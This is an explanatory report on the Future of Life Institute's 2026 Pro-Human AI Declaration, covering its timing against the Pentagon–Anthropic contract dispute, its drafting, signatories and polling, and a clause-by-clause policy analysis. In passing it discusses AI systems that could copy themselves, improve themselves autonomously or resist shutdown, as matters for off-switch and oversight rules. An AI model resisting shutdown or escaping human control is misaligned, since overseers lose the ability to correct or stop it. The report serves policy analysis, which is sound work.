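# The Pro-Human AI Declaration, the Pentagon–Anthropic dispute and American AI rules in 2026

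## The declaration, the Pentagon dispute and the order of events

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (Future of Life Institute, 2026) sets out 33 principles for keeping artificial intelligence under human control. They range from an off-switch for powerful AI systems to criminal penalties for executives whose systems cause catastrophic harm. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of powerful technologies, released the declaration on 4 March 2026 with the backing of faith groups, labor unions, conservative broadcasters and progressive campaigners. That same week, the United States government was cutting ties with Anthropic, a leading American AI company, over limits the company had set on military use of its technology.

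The Future of Life Institute (FLI) was founded in 2014. Its purpose, according to *Our mission*, is to steer technology toward benefiting life and away from "extreme large-scale risks". Anthony Aguirre runs it, Max Tegmark chairs it, and it has about 35 staff in the United States and Europe.

Seven former employees of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, founded Anthropic in 2021. It is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that lets a board weigh safety and social effects alongside profit, according to Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), its lawsuit against the government. Its main product is Claude, a large language model, which is software that learns patterns from very large amounts of text and uses them to answer questions, write code and, when a user gives it tools, carry out whole tasks with little supervision.

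The Pentagon is the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed history between the Pentagon and Anthropic in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for this work always barred the use of Claude for fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans. In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon told the company to replace its restrictions with a term allowing "all lawful purposes" (officials also wrote "any lawful use" and "all lawful uses"). Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

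In its *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California summarized the dispute as two positions. Anthropic held that Claude could not yet be used safely in either role. The Pentagon held that it, not a private company, must decide what its AI tools can safely do.

Organizers and journalists soon connected the declaration with this dispute, and some presented it as the answer to a gap in American law. The dates partly settle whether the declaration was a response to the dispute, to the lack of law behind it, or to neither.

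### The timeline to 9 March 2026

- **9 January.** Pete Hegseth, the secretary who heads the Pentagon, ordered his officials to write "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. They had 180 days.
- **26–28 January.** FLI held a conference in New Orleans. Marianna Richardson, communications director of the G20 Interfaith Forum, gives an account of it in Richardson's *Keep the Future Human*: Aguirre wanted a declaration by the end of the meeting, and the conference closed with one.
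- **9 February.** FLI launched an advertising campaign for AI regulation, Protect What's Human. It planned to spend up to $8 million, starting in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina, as Hardin (2026) announced in *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign*.
- **19–20 February.** FLI surveyed 1,004 likely voters on the declaration's principles and later published the results in the Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026).
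- **24 February.** Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave the company until about 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses.
- **26 February.** Amodei refused in public. Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree, he wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026).
- **27 February.** At 3:47 p.m., before the deadline had passed, President Trump posted an instruction to every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. A little over an hour later Hegseth announced that he was having Anthropic designated a supply chain risk, a formal finding that buying from a supplier endangers national security. Within hours the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, with the help of Anthropic's tools, as Duffy notes in *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*.
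- **3 March.** Hegseth made the designation formal.
- **4 March.** FLI released the declaration. That morning a Pentagon under secretary, Emil Michael, was still sending Amodei contract language and telling him they were "very close". At 8:48 p.m. Eastern time Hegseth sent Anthropic the letter of designation.
- **9 March.** Anthropic sued the Pentagon, 17 other federal bodies and their heads.

### What the order of events establishes

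The line under the published declaration's title, "New Orleans, Jan 26-28, 2026", gives a date a month before the rupture. The date alone proves little, because the text could have changed afterwards. In the 4 March press release, *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition*, Hardin (2026) wrote that the coalition drafted the text at several workshops and finalized it after gathering in New Orleans.

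The Future of Life Institute's web page for the conference and the poll also support the early date. The page has nearly the same principles and looks like a working copy, with a stray label reading "Draft Preamble by FLI", one principle under two headings, and a whole block of text repeated. FLI may have edited the page later, so we can't use it to date the principles. The poll is better evidence. Respondents on 19 and 20 February rated the idea that humans should be able to "understand, guide, limit, and override" AI systems. The published principle uses "proscribe" instead of "limit", but otherwise expresses the same idea in almost the same words. FLI is the source for the survey dates too, but Richardson, who does not work for FLI, also places the declaration at the end of the January meeting. It is therefore very unlikely that the coalition wrote these principles in reply to what Trump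 and Hegseth did on 27 February.

The dispute is older than the declaration, though. Negotiations had been going on since the fall, press coverage of the two sides' positions began in January, and Hegseth's contract memo came out more than two weeks before the conference. People in New Orleans could have had the dispute in mind, but Richardson's account gives no sign that they discussed it. She describes sessions on economic power, human dignity and privacy, and none on weapons or the Pentagon. She mentions Claude once, when Aguirre cited it as an example of the danger, saying it can already write and improve its own code.

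It is harder to tell whether FLI chose the release date with the dispute in mind. An advertising campaign and a poll in February look like preparations for a launch that FLI already intended. The press release mentions neither Anthropic nor the Pentagon. In it, Hardin wrote that the advertising campaign had begun "earlier this month", which was true in February but false on 4 March. This may be a slip, or it may mean that part of the release was written in February. FLI's monthly newsletter, *DoW vs. Anthropic*, which went out the week after the ultimatum, also suggests that the launch was already planned. It covers the dispute and the advertising campaign as separate items and doesn't mention the declaration in either, though an embargo would explain the omission equally well.

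FLI responded directly to the rupture in a separate document, *Statement from Max Tegmark on the Department of War's ultimatum* (2026), published on the day of the government's measures. Tegmark praised Anthropic for standing firm but objected that basic rights "must not be at the mercy of a company's internal policy", which applies to Anthropic as much as to any other company. He wanted lawmakers to put the two limits into law.

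So FLI released the declaration during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, but the coalition did not write it in response. Whether it still met a need its writers did not have in mind depends on what it contains and what kind of rule it is.

### Five kinds of rule, and whom each binds

The declaration is not legally binding. It uses the language of legislation, such as "must" and "should be prohibited", but its signatories agree only with the "spirit" of its principles. A company that builds a powerful system with no off-switch breaks no rule that a court could enforce, even if its chief executive has signed the declaration. The declaration's force is political, because it shows legislators what a group of people want and how many of them want it.

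Companies write usage policies for their customers and can change them whenever they want. Anthropic's general policy forbids, among other things, designing weapons and watching people without their consent. The version for Pentagon work was looser and permitted the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. FLI's newsletter reported that, in the week of the ultimatum, Anthropic was dropping a central pledge of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its set of safety commitments. The company had pledged never to train a system without a guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. This pledge covered Anthropic's own conduct rather than its customers', but the company could also withdraw it without asking anyone outside.

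A usage policy binds a customer as a contract term once the customer agrees to it. Anthropic's two restrictions reached the Pentagon this way, through the partner companies that supplied it with Claude. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called the policy "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it and could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model. One supplier's contract also does not restrict the Pentagon's dealings with other suppliers. Hegseth made this point on 24 February, when he told Amodei that the department had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns.

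An executive order is a formal, binding instruction from the president to federal agencies. It must rest on powers the president already has from the Constitution or Congress, and a later president can revoke it. The Pentagon's two names show the difference between an order and a law. "Department of Defense" comes from a 1949 act of Congress, while "Department of War" comes from an order Trump signed in September 2025. Trump's instruction of 27 February 2026 was less formal than an executive order because it was a post on his own social network, yet agencies began to cut off Claude the same day. Within the Pentagon, Hegseth's January memo similarly binds the officials who write contracts, and it affects a company only when the company signs one.

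A statute is a law passed by a legislature, and it binds everyone it covers, including the government, until the legislature changes it or a court strikes it down. A statute that gives officials a power also limits that power. Hegseth cited section 3252 of title 10 of the United States Code against Anthropic. That law dates from 2010, when Congress worried that foreign adversaries might sabotage military computer systems through their suppliers, and it lets the secretary keep a risky supplier out of sensitive national security systems. Hegseth's post of 27 February went much further and barred everyone who does business with the military from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. The company replied the same day, in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026), that he had no statutory authority for this because the law could reach only the use of Claude in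 Pentagon contract work.

Despite the insults, Amodei agreed with the Pentagon that it, not private companies, makes military decisions. They disagreed about whether a standing limit in a contract amounts to making a military decision. Hegseth called it an attempt to seize "veto power" over operations. Amodei saw it as a supplier declining to sell a product for two uses. He thought the product was not yet reliable enough for one, and that the other was incompatible with democratic values.

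If Anthropic had accepted the Pentagon's term, its contract would have allowed any lawful use. Amodei argued that the law permits a great deal of surveillance. The government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record reveals little, but a capable AI system can combine them into a picture of each person's life across a whole population. He wrote that, to the extent that this is legal, it is because the law has not caught up with AI.

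Tegmark wanted lawmakers to close this gap. The declaration cannot close it alone, but its principles could restrain the Pentagon if Congress wrote them into law, a president ordered agencies to follow them, or a supplier got them into a contract. Anthropic had just tried the contract approach with two restrictions of its own, and the government was expelling it from federal work.

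## How the declaration was drafted and who endorsed it

The declaration's force is political, so it depends on who agreed to it and on what terms. Almost everything on record about the drafting comes from FLI or from people FLI invited. Nguyen (2026) interviewed organizers and guests for The Verge in *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance*. NBC News (2026) published a shorter account on launch day, *Pro-human AI declaration brings together unlikely group calling for trustworthy tech*. The NBC reporter disclosed a fellowship from a journalism center that has received FLI money, and said that neither FLI nor the center had any input.

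### From Manhattan to New Orleans

The drafting began before New Orleans. Joe Allen, of the advocacy group Humans First, is a former correspondent for *War Room*, the show hosted by former Trump strategist Steve Bannon. He told Nguyen that Tegmark had first invited him to a "proof-of-concept" meeting in Manhattan. Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, talked with Tegmark over several months and helped draft the text but could not get to New Orleans. According to NBC News, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the Progressive Democrats of America also helped draft it, and FLI convened the drafters and ran the process.

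By January, much of the text probably existed, and NBC News called the New Orleans gathering a "wider ratification meeting". About 90 people met in a Marriott hotel under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they hear but not reveal who said it. FLI had kept the guest list secret, and nobody knew who else was coming until they walked into the room. Nguyen reported that 94% of attendees approved even the least popular position in the declaration, though FLI had chosen whom to invite.

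Allen described the result to NBC News as "painstaking consensus", but he told Nguyen he was surprised by how quickly everyone agreed. Both could be true if smaller groups had already done the hard bargaining. Allen recalled quick agreement that AI alone should not run lethal autonomous weapons, so the subject seems to have come up, although Richardson described no session on it. Nguyen's article appeared in the week of the rupture with Anthropic, when autonomous weapons were in the news, which may have affected what Allen mentioned.

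FLI invited no one from the large AI companies. Emilia Javorsky, who directs FLI's Futures Program, called this "a very deliberate design choice". She had seen corporate interests dominate other events because of the companies' size and money. FLI had previously included industry figures in its work. Its 2017 conference at Asilomar, California, produced 23 principles for AI research, endorsed by people including Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman. Musk also signed FLI's 2023 open letter asking laboratories to pause their most advanced training for six months, and then started his own AI company.

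Aguirre told Nguyen that the US government had been the only body able to meaningfully control these companies, and that it now wanted them unrestrained. The week the article came out, the government was punishing one of them for keeping more restrictions than it wanted.

Keeping the companies out stopped them from diluting the text, but it also meant the developers who would have to comply had no chance to point out which demands were vague or unworkable.

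The Future of Life Institute (FLI) wrote the preamble, and both the conference page and FLI's published text credit it to the institute. The preamble contains the declaration's most combative passages, including the charges that companies are in a "race to replace" people and that an "influential fringe" wants to alter or replace humanity. The sentence about what signatories agree with comes after the preamble and covers only the principles, so a union or church on the list has not, strictly speaking, endorsed FLI's account of the industry.

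### Two errors in the record

Nguyen placed the meeting in "early January", almost certainly by mistake, since the Future of Life Institute's (FLI) own documents give 26–28 January. The petition page of the campaign group Ekō lists the text as an FLI document of 28 January, the last day of the conference. The Institute for Family Studies' *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026) also gives "early January", but it is a repost of Nguyen's opening, so it doesn't independently support that date.

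Sources also differ on the number of principles. The published declaration has 33, but Agence France-Presse gave the number as 34 in the story that ran as Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026). The agency's count probably includes a duplicate, since the Future of Life Institute printed one principle twice on its conference page. That principle, "Capability Honesty", requires companies to describe their systems' abilities and limits accurately.

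### Who was in the room, and who signed

The Verge reported that the list of attendees was private, but the Future of Life Institute's conference page lists 100 people. Twelve worked for FLI and six for Worldview Studio, which staffed the event, leaving 82 guests. The list is probably incomplete. It is alphabetical and ends at "Tan", and it omits Tegmark as well as Richardson, who wrote about the conference. A few more names would bring the guest count close to Nguyen's 90. The list may also include people who accepted but didn't attend.

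The guests came from organizations that seldom cooperate. Two worked for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, and one was head of analytics at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). Another was Alan Minsky, who runs the Progressive Democrats of America, the group that urged Bernie Sanders to run for president as a Democrat in 2016. The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints sent its head of AI governance. Other guests were a rabbi who runs a group on science and religion, a former adviser to Kamala Harris, and Beatrice Fihn, who led the international campaign for a treaty banning nuclear weapons. The list also included the founder of PauseAI US, which wants AI development to stop for now, and Joann Bogard of Indiana, who campaigns for laws on technology companies because her 15-year-old son died in 2019 after a "choking challenge" spread on social media.

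It also included the heads of two small AI firms, Conjecture and Servitium AI. Nguyen's statement that "no one from the industry was invited" is therefore true of the big developers but not of every company that works on AI.

Heritage, the ACLU and the Electronic Privacy Information Center sent people to the conference, but as of April 2026 none of the three was on the Future of Life Institute's list of endorsing organizations. Other guests, including people from the Federation of American Scientists and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, signed in their own names, but their employers were not on the list. Some of the best-known endorsers do not appear on the conference page, namely Bannon, the broadcaster Glenn Beck, the entrepreneur Richard Branson and Susan Rice, a national security adviser to President Obama.

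FLI wrongly told The Verge that the AFL-CIO, the country's main federation of unions, had signed the declaration. The signatory was the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, a separate body, and The Verge published a correction.

### How opponents could sign the same text

In both the draft and the final version, signatories endorse only the spirit of the principles, so they can object to a particular clause without withdrawing. Many clauses are also broad enough for people with opposing political programs to support. For example, "Shared Prosperity" calls for AI's economic benefits to "be shared broadly" but doesn't specify whether through taxes, wages or cheaper goods, so a socialist and a free-market conservative can both accept it.

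People also had reasons to put their differences aside. Javorsky kept hearing guests say that they would not get to argue about their other issues if they got this one wrong. Allen compared AI to poison in the water supply, which most people would oppose whatever their party. Weingarten told Nguyen that her union could press lawmakers on child safety by itself, but that lawmakers would have more to fear from several unions acting together with religious groups and some allies on the right.

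Two organizations attached reservations. The Project Liberty Institute signed in support of the declaration's "animating vision" but noted that the provisions on liability and on competition in the AI market would need more detail before they could become policy. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute went further and added a supplement on labor rights, published by the Future of Life Institute (FLI) on the declaration's website, in which it rejected the idea that AI adoption is inevitable. This touches on a difference within the coalition, since FLI looks forward in its preamble to "trustworthy and controllable AI tools" that make people more capable, while a union body may want workers to be able to refuse the tools altogether.

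Humans First, Allen's group, endorsed the cross-party declaration but did not remain a cross-party organization itself. In March it held a meeting in a New York church hall to show that AI was not a partisan issue. Jeremy Ornstein, who had made his name in the anti-Trump Sunrise Movement and was on the New Orleans list, helped to organize the meeting. A month later, according to the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA*, the group relaunched as "grassroots conservatives" working for an "America First AI policy".

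### How many signed, and when

NBC News reported on 4 March that more than 40 organizations were behind the declaration. In the press release, Hardin named about a dozen individual endorsers and mentioned "over 100 others". By April the Future of Life Institute listed 310 organizations, and on 5 December it reported totals of 313 organizations and 908 individuals. These totals exclude signatures from Ekō's later petition.

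Almost all the growth in organizations thus came within weeks of the launch, and much of it added little political influence. Fourteen names appear twice in the April list. The list includes the American Federation of Teachers, Public Citizen and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, but also a travel agent, several one-person studios and an entry that reads only "Self". The individuals range from the Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio to a seventh grader. The launch figure of more than 40 is probably a better guide to the coalition's strength than the later 313.

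FLI kept the big companies out of the drafting but let their employees sign. The April list includes a research scientist at Google, an engineer at Google DeepMind and two software engineers at Meta. By December, Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of Microsoft AI, was one of four people FLI named at the top of its signatory count.

It is odd that Suleyman endorsed a declaration that would prohibit the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it. In November 2025, *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for 'superintelligence'* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that Microsoft had begun pursuing superintelligence under Suleyman, who said he wanted the result to serve humanity. A month later, in Bloomberg's *Microsoft Pledges to Create 'Human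 Aligned' Super Intelligence* (2025), he promised to stop work on any system with "the potential to run away from us". He may see that promise as being in the spirit of the declaration, but it lets Microsoft decide when to stop, whereas the declaration would forbid the work until people outside the company were satisfied. His endorsement also does not commit Microsoft to anything.

### What the poll measured

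FLI ran its February poll of 1,004 likely voters with the firm Tavern Research. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Principles* (2026), which gives the full questionnaire and results, the respondents came from web panels, whose members sign up to take surveys. The pollsters weighted the answers by gender, race, education, age, 2024 presidential vote and performance on attention checks, some of which asked about made-up politicians.

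The poll's stated margin of error is ±4.7 percentage points, compared with about ±3.1 for a simple random sample of the same size. The weighting therefore reduced the poll's precision to that of a random sample of about 435 people. The margin doesn't account for any differences between people who join survey panels and other voters.

Respondents first read six pairs of opposing statements and chose the one they agreed with more.

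| Subject of the pair | Declaration's side | Opposing side | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control and off-switches | 77% | 11% | 12% |
| Monopolies and shared benefits | 69% | 16% | 15% |
| Relationships and children | 73% | 15% | 11% |
| Freedom and data rights | 73% | 13% | 14% |
| Company liability | 72% | 15% | 13% |
| All of these together | 80% | 10% | 10% |

FLI advertised the result in the last row most. On that question, 89% of Harris voters and 73% of Trump voters chose the declaration's side.

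The 80% depends heavily on how FLI set up the choice. One statement combined human control, the protection of children and families, privacy, and accountability for harm, while the other combined speed, low barriers and narrow liability, and didn't mention protecting anyone. A voter who wanted off-switches and child protection but worried about lawsuits against small developers had to choose one statement or answer "not sure". The question also came after five others on the same themes, and the questionnaire always lists the declaration's side first.

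The ratings of single principles are more informative, because respondents could agree or disagree with each one on a five-point scale. Support was highest, at 85%, for the principle that people should be able to understand and override AI systems. An off-switch had 83% support, criminal penalties for executives had 77%, and the conditional ban on superintelligence had 69%, with 24% unsure about the ban and 9% against it. Two principles had the lowest support, at 66% each. One calls for democratic support for decisions about AI's role in society, and the other says that AI doing the work of doctors or lawyers must meet those professions' duties.

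The pollsters asked about "Capability Honesty" twice, in identical words. Agreement fell from 83% the first time to 76% near the end, while strong disagreement rose from 1% to 8%. Nearly every principle in the second half of the list drew strong disagreement from 6% to 10% of respondents, including the one against exploiting children. Tired or careless clicking explains this better than real support for exploiting children, so differences of a few points between principles mean little.

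Respondents also saw principles two at a time and picked the one they supported more. Keeping humanity in control came first with 70%, and protecting children from exploitation second with 69%. The superintelligence ban got 43%, and democratic support for AI's role in society came last with 30%. In the press release, Hardin called human control the most popular principle, with 83% agreement, and child protection the second most popular, with 77%, but several other principles had higher agreement than 77%. He seems to have taken the order from the paired choices and the percentages from the ratings.

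FLI called the results a "clear mandate for policymakers". Later polls support the direction of these results but not the size of the margins. In the AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), a June survey of 1,007 likely voters, a majority preferred measures for the safe deployment of AI to either an outright ban or no rules. In a May poll by Fox News (2026), 83% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans put protecting the public interest first, a narrower party gap than FLI found. But six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate AI regulation with other countries, while six in ten Republicans wanted it to act alone.

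FLI's survey was conducted a week before the rupture and did not ask about Anthropic or the Pentagon, so the 80% cannot be a public reaction to the government's penalties. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a closer measure, since it polled 1,397 randomly chosen adults by telephone from 19 to 23 March, after the rupture. In that poll, 74% said the government was not doing enough to regulate AI. Opinion on military uses was much more divided: 51% opposed letting the military use AI to select targets and 36% favored it, while 45% favored military use of AI for surveillance "for security purposes" and 44% opposed it. Neither question matches Anthropic's two restrictions, since a person can still approve a target that AI has selected, and military surveillance need not be mass surveillance of Americans. But the answers give no reason to assume that four in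 five voters would have sided with Anthropic.

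## What the declaration asks for, and what it says about military AI

Each of the 33 principles is one or two sentences long, and few specify who must act. Some, such as the ban on legal personhood for AI, could go into a bill almost unchanged. Others, such as the principle that AI development should create "authentic value", express a hope. The table sorts the principles by type, but only approximately, because the Future of Life Institute published them without these labels.

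| Group | Prohibitions | Duties and liabilities | Rights of individuals | Aspirations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping Humans in Charge | No Superintelligence Race; No Reckless Architectures | Off-Switch; Independent Oversight; Capability Honesty | Meaningful Human Control | Human Control Is Non-Negotiable |
| Avoiding Concentration of Power | No Corporate Welfare | Democratic Authority Over Major Transitions | None | No AI Monopolies; Shared Prosperity; Genuine Value Creation; Avoid Societal Lock-In |
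| Protecting the Human Experience | Child Protection; Right to Grow; No Behavioral Addiction | Pre-Deployment Safety Testing; Bot-or-Not Labeling; No Deceptive Identity | None | Defense of Family and Community Bonds |
| Human Agency and Liberty | No AI Personhood; Psychological Privacy | None | Liberty; Data Rights and Privacy | Trustworthiness; Avoiding Enfeeblement |
| Responsibility and Accountability for AI Companies | No Liability Shield; No Regulatory Capture | Developer Liability; Personal Liability; Independent Safety Standards; Failure Transparency; AI Loyalty | None | None |

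### Keeping humans in charge

The opening principle, that humanity must stay in control and choose what to delegate, does not require anything of anyone in particular. The "Meaningful Human Control" principle is more specific, stating that people should have the "authority and capacity" to understand, guide, proscribe and override AI systems. An operator who has the right to stop a system but cannot follow what it is doing has authority but not capacity. The declaration does not specify whether the developer's staff, the customer or the government should hold this power.

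The most far-reaching clause is the conditional ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would stay in place at least until there was "broad scientific consensus" that safe and controllable development is possible, and "strong public buy-in". Both conditions come from a statement that FLI organized in October 2025, as reported in Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*. Bannon, Beck and Rice also signed that statement. Its signatories wanted a consensus that superintelligence "will be done" safely, whereas the declaration requires only a consensus that it "can be done" safely. This is a lower bar, since scientists could agree that a safe method exists without trusting any company to use it.

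The 2025 statement also came with a working definition, reproduced in thezvi's blog post *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*: AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The declaration has no definition. Even this one would be hard for a regulator to use, because the ban applies to development and nobody can test a system until it exists, so the regulator would need something to measure in advance. Aguirre had already proposed a candidate in the essay *Keep the Future Human*, which shares its title with the New Orleans conference. The essay's website lists hard limits on the computing power that AI systems may use, which governments would enforce through law and the hardware itself. The declaration contains no such limit.

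The declaration also names nobody to judge the two tests. A government could survey AI researchers, ask a national academy or appoint a panel, and these might well give different answers, partly because many of the people who know the most advanced systems work for the companies building them. Public buy-in could mean a poll, a referendum or an act of Congress. A poll would be hard to pass. Transformer reported that 30% of Americans think superhuman AI should never be developed, so support cannot exceed 70% unless some of them change their minds. An act of Congress needs far less agreement than that.

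Under "Off-Switch", powerful AI systems must have mechanisms that let "human operators" shut them down promptly. The clause sets no threshold for "powerful" and no time limit for "promptly", and it is unclear who the operator is. A company that runs a model in its own data centers can switch it off for everyone, but if it publishes the model for anyone to download, each user can stop only their own copy and nobody can stop them all. On a strict reading, the clause would therefore forbid companies from publishing powerful models. The Future of Life Institute's earlier *Vision Into Action Senate AI Roadmap* (2024) made a weaker recommendation, that such models be thoroughly tested in secure environments.

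"No Reckless Architectures" bans companies from designing AI systems so that they can copy themselves, improve themselves autonomously, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction. It sets no conditions for lifting the ban. The word "designed" is hard to interpret, because a model that is good enough at programming and running computers may be able to copy itself even if nobody designed it to. The clause could cover any very capable coding model if the ability alone breaks the rule, but it would cover almost none if the company must have intended the ability.

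"Autonomously" is just as unclear, since a person might approve every change an AI system makes to its successor, or only the finished product. FLI's own position has also varied. Brakel (2026), who directs FLI's policy work, argued in *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement* that governments should press companies to limit the use of AI to build better AI until research has made it safe. This September request is milder than the declaration's ban because it would let some of the work continue.

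"Independent Oversight" would require an outside regulator to review plans for any "highly autonomous" system whose controllability "is not obvious" before anyone develops it, with the power to prohibit it. But *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay from Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute, leaves open how to measure autonomy. The essay treats autonomy as a design decision separate from capability. A customer can have a person approve each step a model takes, or let the same model work alone for a week. A regulator reviewing the model before development may not know which the customer will choose.

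The drafters also named nobody to check companies' descriptions of their systems under "Capability Honesty", the last clause in the group.

### Avoiding concentration of power

The only firm prohibition among the declaration's six principles on power applies to the government, which should not exempt AI corporations from regulatory oversight or bail them out. Congress could write this into law, but it would first have to decide what counts as a bailout, including whether a loan guarantee does.

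The "No AI Monopolies" clause is weaker than its title. It covers only monopolies that "concentrate power, stifle innovation, and imperil entrepreneurship", and it requires that they be avoided without specifying who must act or how. A court could break up a company, a regulator could block a merger, or a government could build an alternative. In 2024 the Future of Life Institute favored government-built alternatives, recommending "public options" such as a national research resource.

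The goals of shared prosperity, genuine value creation and preserving humanity's future options would need much more detail before anyone could enforce them. "Democratic Authority Over Major Transitions" is more specific. It requires democratic support for decisions about AI's role in "transforming work, society, and civic life", and bars companies and governments from making those decisions by decree. The Pro-Human AI Declaration does not specify whether that support must come from a law, a vote or an election victory.

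### Protecting the human experience

These seven principles mostly concern products already on sale. Companies must not exploit children through emotional attachment or stunt their development. The "Right to Grow" clause imposes a prohibition on companies but does not give children a right to sue. AI systems should identify themselves as artificial and should not pass for professionals, claim experiences they lack or use flattery to make people addicted. AI-generated content that people could reasonably mistake for human work must be labelled, but the declaration does not specify whether the developer, the person who posts it or the platform must do this. The principle on family, friendship and faith communities expresses only the hope that AI will not replace them.

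The declaration's most specific demand is that chatbots be tested "like drugs" before release, for increased suicidal thoughts, worsening mental disorders, escalation of acute crises and "other known harms". In the United States, a drug company must run trials and then satisfy the Food and Drug Administration that the drug is safe and effective before selling it. The declaration doesn't ask for any such approval, so a company could find that its chatbot made some users suicidal, release it anyway and still comply with the wording.

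A legislature that added an approval step would need to choose an agency, set the standard for passing and decide how trials should be run. To show that a chatbot increases suicidal thoughts, researchers must compare its users with similar people who do not use it, and they need many of both if the effect is small. Because companies keep changing their chatbots, while a drug's formula stays the same after approval, the law would also have to specify which updates need a new trial.

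### Human agency and liberty

Under "No AI Personhood," the declaration says that legislatures and courts must not make AI systems legal persons, and that designers should not build systems that would "deserve" to be. *The Future of Life Institute Endorses Avoiding the Creation of Digital Minds*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, interprets the second demand as a call to avoid creating AI that can feel. The post suggests that the drafters' motive was probably liability, since a company cannot shift blame onto a system that is not a legal person.

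That explains the first half well but not the second. Denying AI systems legal status is enough to stop companies from blaming them, whether or not the systems can feel anything. The second half would matter only if a machine could have a moral claim to personhood, and there is no accepted test for that.

"Data Rights and Privacy" is the most detailed right in the declaration. It would let people see, correct and delete their personal data in active systems, training sets and "derived inferences", meaning conclusions that software has drawn about them. But deleting a record from a training set does not remove its influence on a model already trained on it, and the declaration does not make clear whether the company would have to retrain the model.

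"Psychological Privacy" would stop AI from exploiting data about users' mental or emotional states. A mental health app needs such data to work, so the provision's effect depends on what counts as exploiting it. "Liberty" would protect speech, religious practice and association from AI. "Trustworthiness" and "Avoiding Enfeeblement" describe qualities that AI systems should have but include no way to check for them.

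### Responsibility of companies

The last group is closest to ordinary law. Companies and other users of AI could not escape responsibility by blaming the system. Developers and the businesses that deploy AI would be liable for defects, for misrepresenting what a system can do and for inadequate safety controls. Deadlines for suing would have to allow for harms that take years to appear.

The clause does not specify whether a developer must pay for harm even after taking every sensible precaution (strict liability) or only if it was careless (negligence). FLI has supported versions of both. Its 2024 recommendations would have held developers responsible for taking "all reasonable measures" to stop others from retraining their models for illegal purposes. The website for Aguirre's essay calls for strict responsibility for developers of highly autonomous, general systems. The choice between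 strict liability and negligence would decide many lawsuits, as would the division of blame between the developer and a business that used the system badly, which the clause also leaves open.

The declaration calls for criminal penalties for executives responsible for "prohibited child-targeted systems" or for systems that cause "catastrophic harm". It doesn't list the prohibited systems or say how severe harm must be to count as catastrophic. It also doesn't specify a mental element, which would distinguish an executive who knew of a danger and went ahead from one who had no reason to suspect it. American courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague for people to know what it forbids, so Congress could not simply copy this clause.

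The remaining principles require independent safety standards, limits on companies' influence over their regulators, and enough transparency to establish why a system caused harm and who is responsible. The "AI Loyalty" principle would hold AI that does the work of doctors, lawyers or therapists to all the duties of those professions. These include mandated reporting, such as telling the authorities about suspected child abuse. An AI therapist would therefore sometimes have to report what a user had said in confidence, which is hard to reconcile with the user's right to delete personal data.

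### Would the declaration have settled the Pentagon dispute?

No clause in the declaration mentions conventional autonomous weapons, state surveillance or government coercion of companies. If Congress had enacted all 33 principles word for word before February 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon would have had to argue from the general clauses.

The declaration has no clause on weapons, which is surprising because Allen recalled quick agreement about them in New Orleans. The Future of Life Institute (FLI)'s conference page has no such clause either, so unless FLI edited the page later, it did not cut one before publication. The drafters may have thought that the clauses on human control already covered weapons.

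The clause's wording fits two opposing arguments about a drone that chooses its own targets within a set area and attacks without a person approving each strike. The Pentagon could argue that this is meaningful human control, because a commander guides the drone by setting the area, rules out certain targets through the rules of attack and can override the drone by calling it back. Anthropic could reply that the clause requires capacity as well as authority. A commander cannot override a decision that takes a fraction of a second, or any decision once enemy jamming has cut the radio link. The opening principle, "Humans should choose how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems", supports the Pentagon's argument, because a commander who launches the drone has made that choice.

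"No Reckless Architectures" might even weaken Anthropic's case. Weapons of mass destruction are usually taken to mean nuclear, chemical, biological and radiological weapons, and a drone carrying ordinary explosives is none of these. Lawyers often infer that omissions from a list are deliberate, so the Pentagon could cite the clause as a sign that Congress meant to allow conventional autonomous weapons. The ban on systems that "resist shutdown" might apply to a drone that ignores incoming signals so that an enemy can't hijack it, but the Pentagon would answer that the drone is resisting the enemy, not its operators.

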